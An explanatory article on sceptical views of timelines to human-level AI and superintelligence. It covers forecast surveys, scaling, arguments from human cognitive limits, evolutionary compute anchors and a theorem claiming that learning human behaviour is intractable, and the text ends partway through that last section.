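# Sceptical views on timelines to superintelligence and the comparison of AI with chemistry, science and engineering

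## What do forecasts of human-level AI predict, and what do sceptics dispute?

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly every intellectual task a person can. Some researchers expect it within a year or two, others expect it late in this century, and a few think it will never arrive. Sceptics expect a long wait or doubt that anyone can predict the date. Some argue that people may not be intelligent enough to build such a system. Others compare AI with chemistry before chemistry became an engineering discipline.

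The dispute sharpened in November 2026, after METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had placed four researchers inside the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), several prominent forecasters then moved their forecasts earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects runaway progress in 2027. A sceptic replied that the METR report "is missing too much", since Anthropic had redacted the most important data.

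### What the terms mean

Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing as human-level AI, but they disagree on what it covers. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) compare this with a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. They conclude that the term has no precise meaning and does not refer to any particular imminent technology.

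AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than human-level AI because it includes cost and covers more than intellectual tasks. The definition concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which only requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

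Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at almost every intellectual task. Some forecasters expect it soon after human-level AI, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that experts disagree about how much this loop would speed up AI progress.

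The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast date can depend on the definition used. One version of the question asks about HLMI, and so about every task. The other asks when every occupation will be "fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The corresponding year for all occupations was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. That is 56 years later, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

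Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years between the HLMI and occupation forecasts in the 2023 round. They could not explain it, but they suggest some possible reasons. People who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work or slow adoption, despite an instruction to ignore adoption. And only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People can therefore cite the same survey to support either an early or a late date.

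Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they refer to different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. On this account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines concern the earliest stage and leave out physical work. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), sees a substantial chance in 2027 of systems that can fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. That forecast is consistent with a late date for the automation of every occupation.

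### How to read a date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A complete timeline assigns probabilities to a range of dates. The single year people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching that level.

A conditional forecast, which assumes that something else is true, can give an earlier date for human-level AI than an unconditional one, even if the forecaster's beliefs are the same. For example, a hypothetical forecaster, Maria, gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% covers later centuries and the possibility that it never arrives. Her median date is 2045. If she is asked to assume that human-level AI will arrive before 2100, she divides each figure by 0.8 so that the chance by 2100 becomes 100%. The chance by 2040 rises from 40% to 50%,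 which moves her median to 2040. A reader who sees "2040" without the condition will think she is more optimistic than she is.

The median also doesn't show how the rest of the probability is spread. A second forecaster could share Maria's median of 2045 but put 30% on arrival by 2030, three times her figure. That difference would matter a good deal to anyone planning for the near term. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

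Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away. They gave others fixed years and asked for probabilities, and the 50% point was 34 years away. They do not know which method is more accurate, and they weight the two equally.

### How developers make present AI systems

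The best-known systems are large language models, which produce text. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers have it predict the next word in a text and measure how far the prediction is from the real word. They call this error the loss. A procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and the developers repeat this across an enormous body of text. Afterwards they usually train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand.

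Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For the leading models it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, as Sarma and colleagues report. Developers pay for the growth because of an empirical regularity known as a scaling law. In its simplest form the loss L falls with compute C as

L = a × C^(−b),

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, every doubling of compute would cut the loss by about 3.4%. Scaling, in the sense that runs through the whole debate, means improving AI in this way: more computation, more data and more parameters, with much the same methods.

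A low loss shows that a model predicts text well. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to test what else it can do. On one broad test of academic knowledge, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. These scores can mislead when test questions have leaked into the training data, or when developers tune their models to the test. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has established how loss and benchmark scores relate to general intelligence, and much of the sceptics' case depends on this point.

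### Four kinds of scepticism

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the sceptics as an eclectic group who mostly reached their views separately. Four claims recur among them. People often treat these claims as a single position, although they conflict in places and need different evidence.

The most sweeping objection is that human-level AI is impossible, a view usually represented by the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent to readers outside, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Fisher and Severini count him among those who think only biology can produce intelligence. But his argument is about understanding, and the person in the room performs very well.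 Forecasts of HLMI are about performance and cost, so one can accept Searle's conclusion and still expect HLMI by 2042.

Other sceptics accept that such a system could exist but doubt that people could build it. The philosopher Colin McGinn comes nearest to this view. He argued that humans cannot understand consciousness, which would make it a case of cognitive closure, a truth permanently beyond the grasp of a given kind of mind. Extending his argument to AI takes two more premises: that human-level AI requires whatever produces consciousness, and that builders must understand what they build. The way developers train present systems gives some reason to doubt the second premise.

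A third group holds that human-level AI is achievable but needs new discoveries that may take decades. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, is the best-known advocate of new methods. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that language models cannot reach human level because they lack an internal model of how the world behaves, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. He proposes a design that would learn abstract representations of the world by observation instead of predicting the next word. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has deeper doubts about how far deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) can go.

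Someone can think that human-level AI needs a fundamental discovery and still believe it could arrive within a decade. LeCun, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. In October 2026, the outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, while only 3.9% said nobody can build it. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held this view while also saying that AGI needs a discovery. A sample of this size and kind cannot represent the field.

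The remaining claim is that human-level AI will come, perhaps soon, but that superintelligence or large effects on society will follow slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects will be slow because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology pays off. The standard precedent is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues counter that software spreads much faster than electric motors, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They also describe a related view that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from AI that far surpasses people, because limits on hardware, data or theoretical insight would slow progress.

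Some sceptics reject forecasts of human-level AI altogether. Fisher and Severini give the example of the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distrusted any long-range prediction of technology. Her objection applies equally to confident forecasts of 2028 and 2098.

### Science problems and engineering problems

The claim about missing discoveries depends on a distinction between engineering problems and science problems. In an engineering problem, people already know the principles but still need design, money, trials and scale. A science problem needs a principle that nobody has yet discovered. Most large projects involve both, and work on one kind of problem can reveal the other. The distinction matters for forecasts because people can't schedule discoveries as they can known steps.

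Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needed only 1,000 times today's training compute and no new ideas. If compute grew by a factor of g each year, reaching that level would take log(1,000) ÷ log(g) years. At recent growth rates of between four- and sixfold a year, that is about four to five years. A shortage of money or electricity could make the estimate wrong, but forecasters can track both and revise the date.

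Suppose that one unknown principle is missing, and that researchers have a 5% chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after n years is 0.95^n. The median wait is then between 13 and 14 years, but there is a 10% chance of success within about two years and a 10% chance that the search lasts more than about 45. Nobody knows whether 5% is the right figure. At 10% a year the median wait falls below seven years, and at 2% it rises to 34. Trend lines do not help, since extrapolating them means assuming that the future will continue the past. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation cannot predict either a breakthrough or a plateau.

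Present AI falls between the two cases. Like engineers, developers can plan the compute for a larger model and estimate its loss before they train it, but they cannot tell from that loss whether the model will have the abilities that LeCun thinks are missing. Optimists expect further scaling and ordinary refinement to supply those abilities, which would make the remaining work mostly engineering. If LeCun is right, part of that work is still science, and forecasts should cover a wider range of dates. Some of those dates could be early, since even with a 5% chance each year, researchers might find the missing principle within two years. A sceptic who says "decades" therefore also has to argue that the yearly chance of finding it is low.

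## Could people lack the intelligence needed to build human-level AI?

Some sceptics think the obstacle to human-level AI is the human mind. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To build a mind, people would have to understand how minds work.
2. People are not intelligent enough to reach that understanding.
3. So people will not build a mind.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. If the necessary understanding is permanently out of reach, people will never build human-level AI, but if they could reach it with a century of work, the argument only supports a late date. Hardly anyone has made the full argument for a permanent limit. Most published versions support one of the premises or reach a narrower conclusion about superintelligence.

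### Mysteries, cognitive closure and the complexity brake

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which people can hope to solve with the kinds of concepts they have, and mysteries, which they can't. He compared people with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one in which the correct turns fall at the prime numbers, because they have no concept of a prime. Human minds also evolved, and Chomsky saw no reason to expect them to be free of such gaps.

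In 1989, McGinn argued that a mind's ways of forming concepts limit what it can understand, which he called cognitive closure. People know their own consciousness through introspection and the brain through their senses, and he argued that neither lets them grasp the property that connects the two. He thought this property was entirely natural, and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

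Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more practical case in 2011, in response to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They argued that to get the software, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent created from scratch. They did not expect this by 2045.

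Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake: the further scientists go in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. If, for instance, each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, a field that doubles its research every ten years will make only one advance per decade. If its research budget stops growing, the wait for each advance will be twice as long as the last, so progress will slow but never stop.

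Believers in a singularity usually assume that people can build the first machine able to improve itself. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that this assumes what they need to prove, since "we may or may not have enough intelligence" to do it. In an extract from his book *2062* published by Scroll.in, he adds that self-improvement might take off only above some level of intelligence. If that tipping point were below human level, people could probably simulate such a machine today and start the process. He concludes that it must be at or above human level, and if it is far above, people might not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

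This is an argument against a singularity, and Walsh accepts that people will probably build human-level AI. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. In the book he gives a longer estimate of at least half a century, and perhaps a century or more, for machines to match people. He argues there that AI needs several breakthroughs and that nobody can predict when they will come, which is different from saying that people can't make them.

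### Does building a mind require understanding it?

People often make things that work before they know why they work. Breeders shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The gap is clearer with current AI, because developers understand the training procedure they wrote well but cannot tell in detail from the resulting parameters how the model solves a problem. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, with partial success so far.

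An older version of the complexity argument shows how much difference training makes. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a mid-2000s article for *Skeptic* magazine, Kassan wrote that AI researchers "don't know what to build, much less how to build it." He estimated that the human cortex has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. A program that simulated it with one line of code per synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. Because large software projects often fail, he put the chance of completing this one at "effectively zero".

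Kassan acknowledged that the program might be short, with all the complexity in the data, but he thought the distinction unimportant. It turned out to matter a great deal, because the program that trains a language model is fairly short and nobody has to write the parameters. His estimate is a reasonable argument against writing a mind by hand, but developers no longer work that way.

Another of his objections, that neural networks have no specification, has held up better. Engineers can test ordinary software against its specification and fix the faults, but when a neural network misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to correct. This makes trained systems hard to trust and may delay their use, although it does not prevent them from becoming capable.

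Kurzweil had another reason for thinking that people could avoid most of the brain's complexity. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. One of them concerns the genome, which contains the brain's inherited design. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. He concludes that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself.

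Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) objects that the information in a seed puts no upper limit on the complexity of what grows from it, because each stage of development adds more. By Kurzweil's reasoning, someone could count the transistors in a processor and claim to know how much information it takes to create all the software that runs on it. The objection is sound, and a short genome does not make the brain easy to understand. But a builder may not need to understand the finished brain. A short recipe is enough if something else supplies the rest, as a body and an upbringing do for a child. For a language model, the training data supply much of the rest. The genome argument leaves open whether anyone can find the right recipe and the right surroundings for it.

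Copying a brain would be another way to build human-level AI without understanding the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports Allen and Greaves's counterargument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the simulator would also need to know how the parts work together. This is a serious problem for copying a brain, but much less of one for building a thinking machine in another way, just as aircraft designers never had to simulate a bird.

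A weaker form of the premise is true, because developers must still understand how to set up a learning process, what experience to give it and how to recognise success. Recognising success could become difficult above human level, because people cannot easily grade an answer that they cannot follow. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, even if the proof was hard to find, but many other answers, including most long-term plans, are hard to check in advance. If human judgement limits training in this way, it affects superintelligence more than human-level AI, which by definition does tasks that some person can already do.

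### Is the understanding beyond human reach?

Even if building a mind did require understanding it, sceptics would still have to show that people can't understand it. This is hard to show because a mystery in Chomsky's sense looks just like a hard problem that nobody has solved yet. Heredity puzzled people for thousands of years, but biologists then went from Mendel's experiments with peas to the structure of DNA within about a century. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. McGinn supports such a limit with an argument as well as the record of failure, but his argument concerns consciousness and doesn't apply to theories of learning, planning and reasoning.

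Science as a whole can also go beyond the limits of one mind. About a hundred mathematicians produced the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and it runs to more than ten thousand pages. In 1976, two mathematicians used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. Few people, if any, could hold either proof in their heads, yet other mathematicians use the results.

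A defender of cognitive closure can reply that a thousand rats are no better at understanding prime numbers than one rat. Cooperation adds time and memory, but it may not add a missing kind of concept. This is a fair reply, although people, unlike rats, can extend their concepts through writing, mathematics and instruments. No one can picture what quantum mechanics describes, but physicists still calculate with it and engineers use it to design transistors. That sort of understanding is usually enough for building things.

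Groups and tools are a better answer to the complexity brake, because the brake is about how much people need to know. More researchers can divide the work, and AI systems may come to share it. The brake is probably real in some fields, and Walsh notes that some people see it in theoretical physics. But Allen and Greaves drew their main evidence from neuroscience, and a slowdown there slows AI only to the extent that AI progress depends on neuroscience.

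Self-understanding might be a special case. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, observes that people can already read their own source code, in the form of DNA, but still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be to overcome this "complexity barrier". The comparison with AI is weaker, though, because AI is easier to experiment on. Nobody can quickly test many edits to a living person's genome, whereas developers can change a copy of an AI system, test it and discard it if it gets worse, without a full theory of how either version works.

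### Can a builder make something more complex than itself?

A related objection is that nothing can build something more complex than itself. Everyday manufacturing seems to support this, since a car factory is more complicated than a car. John von Neumann, the mathematician, examined the question in lectures in the late 1940s and described a machine that gets round it. The machine has three working parts:

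- a constructor, which reads a coded description and builds whatever it describes;
- a copier, which duplicates the description;
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier and then puts the new description into the new machine.

If the description is of the machine itself, the machine builds a replica that can reproduce in turn. If the description also includes one extra part, the machine builds something more complex than itself, which carries the longer description and can pass it on. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make simpler machines, while machines above it can make others that are as complex as themselves or more so.

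His design therefore rules out a general law against anything building something more complex than itself, but it does not explain where a longer and better description would come from. Mutation and selection supply it in nature, and training does something similar in AI. Training has already produced skills that the builders lacked. For example, the engineers behind the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016 could not have beaten him.

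Walsh's doubt about self-improvement is harder to settle. A human-level AI could by definition do AI research about as well as a person, so it could improve AI systems as people already do. Yampolskiy adds that software can work without breaks and copy itself. Walsh would reply that improvement need not accelerate. He imagines a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first adds half of the original intelligence, the next adds a quarter, then an eighth and so on, and the system never exceeds double its starting level.

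Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The mathematics is correct, but the sum grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. An AI that improved in this way could improve without limit, and Walsh could still be right that there would be no runaway growth in its intelligence.

Walsh also argues that speed alone will not help, because a dog that thinks faster will still not play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues more convincingly that an AI might develop more powerful mental representations, so its thinking could differ from a person's in quality as well as speed. Whether an AI would develop them is an empirical question.

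### The evolutionary reply

The best-known reply to the human-limits argument is that evolution produced intelligence without a theory of the mind or any ability to plan. Variants that reproduce persist and the rest disappear, and over a very long time this process produced people.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) traces the argument to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec argued that animal minds show that intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. Chalmers (2010) set the argument out as premises and a conclusion: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means; if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long; therefore, they probably will.

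The argument shows that producing a mind does not require understanding it. A single success by a blind process is enough to establish this, even if the success was a fluke. The argument gives much less support to the conclusion that matters for timelines, which is that producing a mind is not very hard and people will therefore probably manage it soon. That conclusion needs further support.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments from evolution that people could build human-level AI. The argument from problem difficulty is that if evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, workable designs can't be all that rare, and engineers should be able to find one. They point out that this requires optimism about engineers, which has to be justified by something other than evolution. The second argument is based on evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that generate variants,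 test them and breed from the best. If people could run such a program on the scale of natural history, which would take an enormous amount of computing power, they could repeat what evolution did. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve.

### The objection from observer selection

That assumption is flawed because people would see that evolution had produced intelligence however unlikely this had been. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, every civilisation that wonders about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that everyone in it had won, whatever the odds.

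Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Whether intelligence is easy or hard to produce, observers are certain to find that it evolved on their planet. So the mere fact that humans exist is not evidence for either hypothesis.

Whether that reasoning is right depends on an unsettled question about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

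On the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all existing observers. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. If you are in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. There are 100 times as many people after tails, which cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

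These rules lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under self-sampling, the objection holds, and the existence of humans is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Under self-indication, a universe in which intelligence is common contains many more observers, so someone who started undecided would conclude that easy evolution is 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that almost no evidence from biology could outweigh this factor, which some people will take as a reason to distrust self-indication. A sceptic about AI can reasonably use self-sampling and look for better evidence.

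#### Evidence that escapes the objection

People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, so better evidence comes from other branches of the tree of life, where human existence did not require intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, also use tools. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants, whose line split from the human one about 100 million years ago, are another example.

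Biologists call this convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in different lineages. It suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to something like a crow's mind does not take extraordinary luck, but luck could still have mattered at other points. Shulman, in slides on the same subject, lists three readings of the evidence: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the shared ancestor may by luck have had a kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In the third case, an engineer who starts without that kind of design might find the problem much harder than the animal evidence suggests.

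The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Suppose that intelligence required a number of hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole time that a planet can support life. On the rare planets where all of them happen, the chance that n such steps are finished by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. If T is the whole habitable period and t is the time that evolution actually took, then

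chance of finishing by time t, given success within T = (t/T)^n.

Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of appearing that early is 0.8^7, or about 21%, which matches a figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from the economist Robin Hanson. With a hundred, it would be about 2 in 10 billion. So the model allows a few very unlikely steps but counts strongly against hundreds of them. It also suggests that at most one happened in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

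Some evidence about timing, however, counts against the optimists. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence took nearly as long to evolve as Earth will stay habitable. He said this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence were easy to evolve, because it should then have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it probably never appears on most planets like Earth. Shulman and Bostrom think the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. In their view, the evidence moderately supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, at least once nervous systems existed.

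Evidence from AI research avoids most of the selection problem. People would exist whether or not neural networks could learn to write programs, so the fact that they can is ordinary evidence about how hard it is to find useful designs. But it is not evidence about the abilities that such systems lack, which are the ones in dispute.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Another approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to do what evolution did. The best-known estimate is in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She used figures from biology, which she called "biological anchors", to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck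 to progress.

Her evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals, from the first creatures with neurons to modern humans. She took the period as about 10^16 seconds and the combined rate as about 10^25 operations per second:

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

The largest published estimate of the computation used to train a model released in 2025 is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating evolution would therefore take 200 trillion (2 × 10^14) times as much. If training computation kept growing fivefold each year, closing the gap would take log(2 × 10^14) ÷ log(5), or about 20 years. It would take about 24 years at fourfold growth and 18 at sixfold.

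Such growth may well not last that long, since much of it has come from spending more money on more chips. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing the same gap through better hardware alone would take about 96 years. Karnofsky writes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that, in Cotra's projections, a computation of this size becomes affordable by 2100.

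The total is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any one time. Even a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, which would raise Cotra's total to around 10^44. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead estimate how much computation all the sunlight that has reached Earth could have powered at the efficiency of a human body or brain. Their draft gives upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. At fivefold annual growth, each factor of ten in the total adds or removes about 17 months.

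#### Why the figure is closer to an upper bound than a forecast

Engineers have good reason to expect to need much less than 10^41 FLOP. Most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Much of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems, for example, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers can select for intelligence directly and skip the rest. Training is also a more directed search than random mutation, because each adjustment is calculated to reduce error.

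Nobody knows how much this saves. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. Saving five orders would cut the 20-year figure to about 13 years, and saving ten would cut it to about six. Saving 25 would mean developers passed the requirement long ago. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough to make rerunning evolution practical.

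Other estimates from the same report are lower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its central training requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The evolution anchor is at the top of that range. At fivefold growth, training runs would reach the central figure in about 14 years.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical review, notes that Cotra's estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, with the lowest anchor based on the computation in a single human lifetime. The largest models of 2025 had already used about 500 times that lowest amount. If computation on that scale were enough, human-level AI should have arrived already. Either machines learn much less efficiently than people do, or something other than computation is missing. The review also objects that all the anchors depend on one estimate of how much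 computing a human brain does, so an error in that estimate would affect them all.

The evolution anchor is not a strict upper bound either. Animals evolved in the physical world, but a computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate their surroundings. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that Cotra's figure omits this computation. Shulman and Bostrom think a simplified environment would probably be enough, and might even be better, since its designers could reward reasoning directly. Observer selection could raise the computation needed much further. If intelligence evolved on only one in a million planets like Earth, a program that repeated Earth's history once would probably fail, and a reliable rerun might need a million attempts, bringing the total to 10^47 FLOP.

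Even with enough computation, people would still have to decide what the system should practise and how to score it. Karnofsky, who finds the anchors useful for setting rough limits on timelines, accepts that this could prove prohibitively difficult. He gives transformative AI a two-in-three chance of arriving by 2100, although Cotra projects that even a full repeat of evolution would be affordable by then. The remaining third allows for obstacles that more computing power would not remove, such as tasks for which nobody can devise suitable training.

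## Has anyone proved that human-level AI is out of practical reach?

Nobody has proved this, although several people have claimed to. Developers can train systems they do not understand, so a sceptic who wants a firm limit has to show either that training cannot produce human-level AI or that no machine can do what minds do. The most precise attempt is a theorem about how hard it is to learn from examples of human behaviour. Others use complex systems theory and a famous result in logic.

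### What makes a problem intractable

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. One example is the problem of finding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. The obvious method is to try every combination. Fifty numbers have about 10^15 combinations, which a computer checking a billion per second would finish in 13 days. A hundred numbers have about 10^30, and the same computer would need 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but if the numbers can be any size, the time taken by every known method still grows exponentially.

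A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of size n in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps, where c is fixed. The adding-up problem, known as subset sum, is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved it, so NP-hardness shows that a problem is intractable only if the conjecture is true.

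### The theorem about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-level AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train an AI on records of human behaviour. She has much better conditions than any real engineer, because her data contain no errors and she can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

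Each record pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The records come from a probability distribution D, and n is the length of a situation. Ingenia must find a program A that fits within a fixed amount of memory, K, and picks suitable behaviours slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that people might show in situation s, the requirement is

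Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the success rate of a random choice. The second is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program also shrinks no faster than that.

This is a very low bar. Suppose behaviours are strings of 100 binary digits and a million of them would be suitable in a given situation. A random choice would succeed about 8 times in 10^25. If the required margin over chance were one in a million, a program that behaved suitably once in a million attempts would nearly pass, and one that did so twice would pass easily.

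The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. It supplies samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- a fast program of size k or less predicts every label correctly;
- no program of size k or less predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to find out which. Van Rooij and her colleagues show that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone could give Ingenia's method the samples, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. They could test the resulting program on new samples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. If it clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, because otherwise no program of that size could do so. If it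 didn't, a perfect program almost certainly would not exist, because otherwise Ingenia's method would probably have found one that beat a coin toss. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, Ingenia's problem can't have one either.

The theorem therefore rules out a polynomial-time method that works for every distribution D that a fast process can generate. Like other results of this kind, it depends on an unproven assumption, in this case a version of P ≠ NP that covers methods using random choices.

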